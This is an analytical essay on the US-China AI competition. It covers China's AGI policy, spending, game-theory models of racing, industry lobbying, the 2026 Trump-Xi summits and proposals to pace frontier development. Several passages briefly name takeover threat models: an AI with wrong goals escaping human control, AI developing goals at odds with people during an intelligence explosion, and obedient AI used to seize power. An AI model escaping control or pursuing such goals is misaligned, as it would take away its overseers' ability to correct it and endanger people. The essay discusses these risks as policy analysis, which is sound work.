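The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is China's most comprehensive national blueprint for AI. It encourages faster adoption of AI in virtually every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035. It aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the document, and likened it to Internet+, a 2015 programme for spreading the internet through Chinese industry. The omission is good evidence about China's priorities, but it doesn't prove indifference to AGI, because the State Council also called for research on several different approaches to AI.

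AGI then appeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026 and which sets national policy until 2030. The government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post complained that the most important invention in history got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A commenter thought its inclusion in the plan still mattered, because the goals in a five-year plan usually affect who gets promoted. But this goal probably has less effect on promotions, because officials can hardly fail to "explore".

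Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's reference to AGI the first explicit one in a major Chinese national policy document. The consultancy suggests the verb is cautious because Beijing may doubt that building ever larger models is the only way to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a newsletter on Chinese policy, also describes the reference as notable but brief. Much of the surrounding text repeats the AI+ Initiative almost word for word.

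ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the phrase can no longer be read as "general-purpose AI", because the drafters of the 2026 plan treated AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks. This is a good argument about what the term now means in Beijing, but it doesn't settle how much the government cares about AGI. The length of the passage is still the better guide to that.

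### What Chinese companies want

Chinese technology executives talk about AGI much more openly. Leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing it, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

Some Chinese companies have gone further in recent months. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they have thought less about the kind of AI that might give one country a decisive lead.

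Chinese researchers also disagree with Silicon Valley, and with each other, about how to build AGI. American companies have mostly bet on giving language models more compute. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe real AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

This complicates the familiar contrast between Americans who pursue AGI and Chinese who pursue applications. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) documents Chinese state support for putting AI into robots and drones, both to make money and as a path to AGI. CSET's report *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a similar hope there that exposing AI to real-world problems will make it more general. Someone who holds Zhu's view would see putting robots in factories as both industrial policy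 and AGI research.

The Jamestown Foundation draws the strongest conclusion from this, arguing that China has joined frontier research and deployment in "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power", with AGI as a critical objective. But on this reading almost anything China does with AI counts as pursuing AGI, even buying robots that it would also buy if it only wanted better factories.

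In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses four "lenses", or ways of interpreting events in China, to assess whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. He concludes that no single lens is enough and that the truth is probably "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. In his view, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and it might never be. The documents support him. The main AI policy of August 2025 did not mention AGI, but the national plan seven months later did so tentatively.

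### Has Beijing's position changed since July 2026?

Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took his presence as a sign that Beijing was turning AI from a technology priority into a central part of its geopolitical strategy. The strategy Xi presented was about influence abroad. He promised more support to developing countries and promoted a new international AI organization, based in Shanghai, with 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. He again praised open-source AI as a public good, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

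In September, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley that AI might destroy humanity, China dismissed the talk as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned instead that hostile forces could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China" and endanger the country's political system.

On 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect of it and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather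 than a change of policy.

Still, a party journal has at least discussed an intelligence explosion, the idea that makes AGI seem worth racing for. Chinese leaders who took the idea seriously could conclude that they must reach AGI first, or that nobody should hurry. Their announcements since then don't show which conclusion they have drawn.

### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, has called the race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers regard today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one. They added that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and might not even want it. When Chinese models began to match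 Western ones in 2024, the government promoted adoption and showed no sign of starting a Manhattan Project for AGI.

In their view, the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies", which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. These companies would have reason to compete even without China, since each wants the others' customers and investors. China is also a convenient argument against regulation. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

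In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he calls the idea that two states are already racing for this decisive advantage a fiction, and a dangerous one because it could come true if each side acts on it. Transformer reports an example from the 2025 Shanghai conference, where a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. This anecdote shows how the process might work, though not how common it is.

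Transformer's article is not independent support for this argument, because its author wrote the underlying paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Chan's testimony is better support. In April 2026 he told the House select committee on China that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to strengthen the whole economy (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He later described these policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they believe strongly in AI but not in AGI.

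Even so, Americans are not the only ones who see a race. In the podcast where Chan used that phrase (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*), the former White House official David Edelman said that the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China". He thought Americans mostly use it to justify policies after the fact. Chan and Edelman can both be right if China is racing to be richer and less dependent on foreign technology.

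### Could China win a race it hasn't entered?

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer in the race and a Skeptic. The Skeptic has the stronger case on government policy, but the Believer doesn't need to show that Beijing has already committed itself to racing.

China may be hiding its AGI efforts. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* warns that the United States and its allies lack the means to follow Chinese work on AGI in enough detail, and that agreements based on trust depend on Chinese scientists continuing to publish. This is a fair reason to be less certain about what happens inside laboratories. A new training method can stay secret for months, but the data centres and power lines that a large project needs are much harder to hide. Secrecy is therefore a stronger objection for those who think AGI depends on a clever idea than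 for those who think it depends on enormous amounts of compute, as most American advocates of chip controls do.

China could also follow closely without trying to be first. VandeHei reports that most experts put its best models about half a year behind America's, built with a fraction of the investment. A follower can copy published methods, learn from its rivals' mistakes and distil their models. If AGI brings a lasting advantage only to a country with a long lead, America's half-year lead may be too short, even if China isn't trying to come first. Amodei's fear that China could make greater military use of equally capable AI doesn't depend on Chinese intentions about AGI either.

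China's government can move fast, which strengthens the reply I find hardest to dismiss. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay imagined the party waking up to AGI, wrote that the picture could look very different "if and when the CCP mobilizes". Trivium China noted that AI agents had become popular only a few months before the Five-Year Plan, and the drafters still included them.

Semiconductors are a better precedent. Chan told the committee that Chinese leaders began a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make their own chips after American controls cut off Huawei's suppliers and then China's access to the best AI chips. *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, uses the same phrase in urging Congress to fund such a program for AGI. So far neither country has one.

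Because China may start pursuing AGI late, Washington has a reason to restrict chips before Beijing decides it needs them for that purpose. Washington should also avoid repeatedly announcing a race, since Chinese leaders hear those announcements and might decide to join.

### Several contests at once

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, thinks the United States and China are not in a single race, even if both want to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, he divides the competition into the most advanced models, the chips and data centres that run them, influence over the technology other countries use, and the use of AI in machines such as robots, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in different areas and neither wins outright.

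The United States leads in the first two. Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. American models are still the best, and American companies earn far more from them.

China is strong in the other two. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, because developers can run them cheaply and adapt them. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to VandeHei, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China also has plenty of electricity for data centres, having added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.

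Observers don't always agree on who is ahead. VandeHei says China is "crushing" the United States in self-driving cars, while Chan says the American companies Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the leaders. One may be thinking of the number of vehicles and the other of the quality of the software.

Edelman uses 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, to show why the other contests matter. The United States built its 5G networks, but its security officials were dismayed to find that the networks relied on hardware made elsewhere. American Affairs similarly argues that China rose as a manufacturer by selling good-enough products at very low prices. Americans who judge the AI contest only by model scores, data centres and forecasts of AGI could miss the same thing happening again.

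A weakness of the argument for several contests is that it assumes they stay separate. If AI could soon do most of the work of designing robots, chips and factories, the country with the best models might catch up everywhere else. Kahl's picture is therefore most convincing if AGI is some way off, or if turning it into working machines remains slow. China's advantage in factories and power would also be worth most under those conditions.

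### Who is spending what

Spending shows the difference in approach more clearly than speeches do. Most of the figures below come from Chan's testimony. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the plan for a national computing grid that would run mostly on Chinese chips.

| Spender | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | Planned spending in 2026, as of April (Chan) |
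| Microsoft alone | About $80 billion | AI capital spending in 2025 (Chan) |
| Alibaba | Over $53 billion | Planned AI investment over three years (Chan) |
| Chinese national computing grid | $295 billion | Planned data centres (Udinmwen) |
| Chinese state venture fund | $138 billion | New technologies, with robots a key target (Chan) |
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | $13 billion | Total invested (Transformer) |
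| Zhipu | About $2 billion | Total raised, including its share offering (Transformer) |

Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year. The four American companies planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, about nine times as much. Even the Chinese computing grid would cost less than half of what those four planned to spend in 2026 alone. In June 2026 Chan cited estimates that American spending on data centres would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

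These sums show that China isn't pursuing AGI on anything like the American scale, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it wants to. The American total includes spending on ordinary cloud services, and the table leaves out other large Chinese companies. More importantly, Chinese companies spend less partly because they have less capital and can't freely buy the best chips. A company that desperately wanted AGI but couldn't get Nvidia's chips might have the same budget as one that had no interest in AGI.

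### What would show that China had begun to race

The clearest sign that China was pursuing AGI as a state project would be the government taking chips from many companies and cities and giving them to one or two laboratories to train a single model. Transformer says any serious state-led attempt at AGI, as Silicon Valley defines it, would require centralized compute, and it found no concerted move to centralize it. The national computing grid will serve the AI+ Initiative if Beijing rents the capacity to thousands of businesses, but the same machines could later train one enormous model, so it is worth watching who gets to use them.

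A change in official targets would be nearly as telling. A deadline, a budget and a responsible ministry would commit the government to pursuing AGI in a way that a plan to "explore" it does not. State funding for the automated research that Zhipu wants to do would also be a commitment.

Beijing might also stop Chinese companies from giving their best models away. A government that expected AGI to bring decisive power would be unlikely to let foreigners download its country's most advanced models. At the July conference, the heads of Chinese laboratories said they felt no pressure to close their models, but the Asia Society noted public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Restrictions alone would not show that China was racing to AGI, since a government might impose them to prevent misuse or to protect its companies' profits. If Beijing also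 centralized compute, the two policies together would be hard to explain without a race.

Other developments would be much weaker evidence. China's leaders have wanted to lead the world in AI since 2017, so another speech about leadership adds little. More robots and better domestic chips would help China pursue AGI, but it wants both regardless of AGI. Stokes recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. That would give Washington better evidence than the wording of Chinese plans, and might let it notice a change of course before Beijing announced one.

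## Should competition with China come before everything else?

A government can treat China as its main rival and still regulate AI companies, pay for safety research and negotiate with Beijing. The China claim, as Farrell words it, goes further because if competition "is everything", the United States should put its lead first whenever a safety rule or an agreement would reduce it. This makes sense only if restraint would reduce the lead a lot, and if the benefits of the lead outweigh the added risk of accidents and conflicts from racing. Supporters have a serious argument, but it depends heavily on how dangerous they think the technology is and on what they expect China to do.

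### The case for putting competition first

Supporters' first argument is about political values. They expect the country that makes the most capable AI to influence how everyone else uses it, in policing and war as well as in offices. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military power (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Democratic governments can abuse AI too, but voters and courts have some power to stop them. In the worst case, an authoritarian state would use a decisive strategic advantage to make its rule permanent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, calls this the most common fear among people who favor it.

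Supporters also point out that American laws don't bind Chinese companies. If Congress made American companies test each new model for three months, and China did nothing similar, the American lead could shrink by up to three months with each model. China might still produce dangerous AI as soon as it would have otherwise, leaving the United States with less influence over the technology and little added safety.

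Speed may even help safety. Researchers find it hard to learn how to control a very capable system before anyone has built one, and such systems could do some of the safety research. Aschenbrenner added that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it to make AI safe. A country that is only just ahead could lose its lead if it stopped to check its work.

The point about one-sided restraint is the hardest for critics to answer, but it is an argument against acting alone, not against a rule that both countries adopt.

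### Two games

Much of the disagreement depends on one number in a simple model. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build very powerful AI and holding back. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what a country gets from each combination of choices.

| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 or 3 | 2 |

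If racing alone is worth 5, a country gains more by racing while its rival waits than it would if both waited, which is worth 4 to each. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, since 5 beats 4 and 2 beats 0. Both countries reason this way and end up with 2 each, although they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a country that is certain its rival will wait still does best by racing.

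Now suppose that racing alone pays only 3, because the technology is dangerous to whoever builds it in a hurry. Each country would rather restrain if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. This is a stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag together or a small animal alone. The best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the other side will hold back:

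- Restraint pays 4*p* on average.
- Racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2.
- Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so when *p* is more than two-thirds.

If China is 50% likely to hold back, the United States would expect 2.5 from racing and 2 from holding back. At 80%, the United States would expect 2.8 from racing and 3.2 from holding back. So someone can believe that AI is dangerous to its builder and that China is 60% likely to hold back, and still reasonably choose to race.

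Policy can change both *p* and the payoffs. Inspections that let each side see what the other is doing could raise *p*. A penalty of more than one point for racing alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a race is worse than people think, and each side gets 1 point instead of 2, the threshold in the stag hunt falls from two-thirds to a half.

### Is it really a stag hunt?

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), Babic and Wong, two scholars at the University of Hong Kong, argue that a race is normally over something only one side can enjoy. Many people can use an AI model at once, although its owner can shut some of them out, as OpenAI did with users in China. The United States and China could therefore both gain from trading in AI and from preventing mistakes, such as the reckless use of AI in a conflict.

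This describes AI well as a product, but it doesn't address the hawks' worry about military power. Two countries can't both have the stronger army, even though they can share a translation program. If AI gives the leading country military power over the other, racing alone may still have a payoff of 5, even if the software is easy to share.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, for the sake of argument, the hawks' premises that AGI is feasible soon and could bring a decisive strategic advantage. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0, and then change three of these values.

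They cut mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. The best known is that an AI with the wrong goals could escape human control. Even if researchers solve that problem, a small group could use obedient AI to seize power, or a country that feared losing the race could start a war to stop its rival. AI that locates hidden submarines and missile launchers would also threaten each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would give both a reason to fire early in a crisis. Racing leaves less time to address these dangers. If it doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. And a test that finds a model unsafe is of little use if the developer keeps going for fear of falling behind.

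Next, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, and the resulting game is a stag hunt.

The last change, a bonus for cooperation, matters more than they acknowledge. After the first two changes, their numbers still give racing the same payoff as restraint if the rival restrains itself, and a higher one if the rival races. A cautious government would therefore race, even though they say racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Only the bonus makes restraint better, and they explicitly leave aside how likely the necessary cooperation is. With their final numbers, restraint is better if the chance that the rival restrains itself is above one-third, though they warn readers to rely only on the order of the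 payoffs.

In another respect, their case is stronger than they present it. They subtract the dangers only from the payoff when both countries race, although a country racing alone would face many of them too. They also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than losing to a rival. A reader who thinks there is a substantial chance of losing control of AI should give racing alone a payoff well below 3.

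Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what the United States should do if China is certain to race, because they think no country is certain to. They argue that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely, and China does not appear to have committed to racing so far. Their answer is reasonable for now, but their paper offers Washington no advice if Beijing were to commit.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall and the same two philosophers, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. They acknowledge reasons to doubt the risk of war. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and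 much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war.

They also answer Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead. His plan works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and if Washington then chooses to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States.

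Their most practical suggestion requires very little trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want a rogue Soviet officer to start a war. The United States has a similar interest in Chinese AI staying under Chinese control, so it can share some safety research even if China races. But methods for making AI do what its owner wants can also make it a better product or weapon, so officials would have to choose what to share.

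### How companies use the race against regulation

In American politics, people often cite competition with China when they argue about domestic law. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer. As early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition could leave the United States behind Chinese competitors.

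The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, California's AI safety-testing bill, would help China. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Abiri notes that supporters of the ban said the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. Congress did not enact the ban.

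OpenAI's submission to the government for the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, brought it into every proposal. These included looser copyright rules for training data and faster construction of data centres. Since OpenAI used China to justify every proposal, it probably wanted at least some of them anyway.

The argument has also reached election campaigns. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The group raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs of its own and funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 telling voters that the country was in an AI race with China.

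Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters say that sacrificing regulation will bring a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater national security. He thinks it will bring none of these.

Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a country gives up safety rules to stay ahead, the resulting danger may therefore last much longer than its lead. A hawk could reply that a small lead is a reason to hurry. Abiri's figures count against deregulation only if a short lead has little value, which is false if the winner claim is true.

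On innovation, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. The comparison with AI is encouraging but loose, and he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. Engineers know from an exhaust standard what they need to improve, but a rule that delays a model until its developer proves it safe may only slow development, particularly when nobody agrees on what proof would look like.

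His argument about security is stronger. Without rules on testing or on who may order synthetic DNA, companies could spread tools for making biological weapons to America's enemies as well as its friends. Moving faster would not prevent that. But American rules can't stop someone from downloading a dangerous Chinese model, so this risk is also a reason for an agreement with China.

All this money and lobbying does not show that the race argument is wrong. A company that would profit from the defeat of a safety bill may still be right that the bill would help China, and Transformer accepts that some people who talk about the race are sincere. The other side has interests too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic. Such interests are a reason to check what someone says, as an American official did after Altman warned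 in 2017 about a secret Chinese project.

Some AI rules would delay American companies far more than others. A safety test that a company runs alongside its ordinary product testing may add almost no delay, in which case dropping it would gain nothing on China. A licence that took a year to obtain could use up the entire American lead. Checking how much delay a particular rule would cause is therefore more useful than applying the slogan that competition comes first, which makes no distinction between the two.

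### Three summits and a channel

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their governments have begun to cooperate on AI safety while continuing to compete.

When Trump went to Beijing in May, he and Xi appear to have said little about AI beyond shared safety standards, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. Observers had expected AI and chips to be near the top of the agenda, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had joined the trip at the last minute. The US trade representative said the leaders had not discussed chip controls at all. Afterwards, China announced a dialogue on AI without giving a date. A week later, the United States had made no similar announcement.

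The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more hopeful and saw a more pragmatic approach to AI.

Mythos, an American model with formidable hacking abilities, had given both governments a reason to talk. Anthropic had recently made it available to a limited group. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the China specialist Lizzi Lee explained that Beijing first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools from China while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed to them. Lee expected Beijing to pursue safety rules while speeding up the use of AI agents. China's worry came from being behind, which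 fits Anthropic's view that talks go better when the United States is ahead. It also shows that China can want a safety agreement out of self-interest.

Xi came to Washington in late September. After three days of meetings, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs and said China's one-page statement gave few details. But Wang Zichen, a Beijing analyst, thought the emphasis on regular contact between officials might make the relationship more stable than friendship between the two presidents could.

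The two governments used different names for the talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text suggests that Beijing felt no need to use it.

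Washington had just tightened its chip rules when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the meeting was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

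Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the most specific result so far, but even an officer who has only ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is "involved" in the decision. Rendall and colleagues warn that commanders may rely too heavily on AI in a crisis, and a promise to keep humans involved does not prevent that.

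BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, a phrase that could cover almost anything. It added that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

The reported commitments are about talking, handling incidents and keeping people in military decisions. None of them stops either country from training a more powerful model. If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, the channel may prevent an accident from becoming a war but won't slow the race. In a stag hunt it could do more, because each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Even then, each country would need a way to check the other's promises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest monitoring large data centres, though they expect this to become harder as developers learn to build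 powerful AI with less computing power.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei accepts more of the four claims than almost anyone else in the debate, yet in September 2026 he called for slower AI development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Trump played down such warnings and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

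In November Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require companies with the most advanced models to assess their risks, accept outside testing and allow independent evaluators to work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

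The waiting period applies when recursive self-improvement would begin. According to the winner claim, a lead becomes most valuable then. This is also when people could most easily lose control, since tests designed for one system may be inadequate for its more capable successor. Someone who believes in rapid self-improvement therefore has reason both to hurry and to be careful, and Amodei's plan is meant to allow for both.

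American legislation would not make Chinese laboratories wait, so the effect of a waiting period depends on how far ahead the United States is. If the lead is about six months, one waiting period could use up between a third and a half of it. If the lead is 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic thinks tighter controls on chips and distillation could produce by 2028, one waiting period would use up a quarter at most. These are upper limits, because a company could continue other research while it waited. Chip controls and pacing can therefore belong to the same strategy, in which the controls create a lead and the country gives up some of it for safety. The strategy's weakness is that several waiting periods in a row could use up a short lead unless China slowed down too.

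The employees' letter instead focuses on tools for pacing AI across borders, which could let each government see whether the other was keeping its word. That would make restraint more likely in the stag hunt. Amodei's bill could take effect sooner, but the letter deals more directly with China.

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. So one company can pause without weakening America's position much, but the pause gives the world very little extra time.

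Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping regulation to benefit themselves. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor might not, and a government with the power to block training could end up protecting the companies already ahead. Support from the heads of rival laboratories doesn't remove the suspicion, since established companies can all gain from keeping others out.

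Sacks's objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Compulsory assessments would cost a small company proportionately more. The waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give everyone else time to catch up. Congress could address much of the objection by applying the rules only to developers that spend enormous sums on training.

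## How near is AGI?

The claim that AGI is near lost support in Washington during 2025. In January, Farrell told Luce that he did not believe AGI was close. In August, Schmidt and Xu wrote that nobody knows how soon it will arrive. Krishnan, the White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

Schmidt and Xu wrote that little is known about how soon AGI will arrive, and almost nothing short of AGI itself could refute that claim. Krishnan made a bolder claim, which could be true only if progress had slowed so much that nobody could reasonably expect AGI within a few years. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

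### What AI has done since 2025

Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. An OpenAI system solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems, as Todd recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Schmidt was one of the few people who had predicted this, in July 2025, a month before he and Xu cast doubt on dates for AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

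The evaluation group METR tracks how long a software task AI can finish, measured by the time it would take a skilled person. Most forecasters on one expert panel thought the best models would finish three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The models reached that level in April.

AI companies also use AI far more in their own research than they used to. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) collected some of the figures in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest-using tenth of researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. The OpenAI figure measures how much researchers use AI, not how much it helps them, and Anthropic decides for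 itself what counts as leading.

Current AI still does much ordinary work poorly. The research group Epoch AI tested whether six models could replace its staff by giving them 11 tasks from its own office, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet". Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI remains worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium problem cannot edit his videos. Todd adds that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output so far, as most forecasters expected.

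Krishnan's verdict therefore looks premature. Farrell's doubts have held up better because they are about what kind of thing these models are, and a system can be very good at proofs without being a general substitute for people.

### How one group's forecast moved

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. It regularly publishes its forecasts and the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can see why the forecasts change.

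Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's main forecast was for when an AI company would have an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date, the one he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

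They had two main reasons. First, the length of the tasks that AI could finish was growing faster than they had thought. They had estimated that it doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half. Second, a new Claude model impressed Kokotajlo. He had assumed that AI would need to handle tasks of about three years before it could replace programmers, and he cut this to one year. With a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

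In August, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is a more demanding milestone, reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

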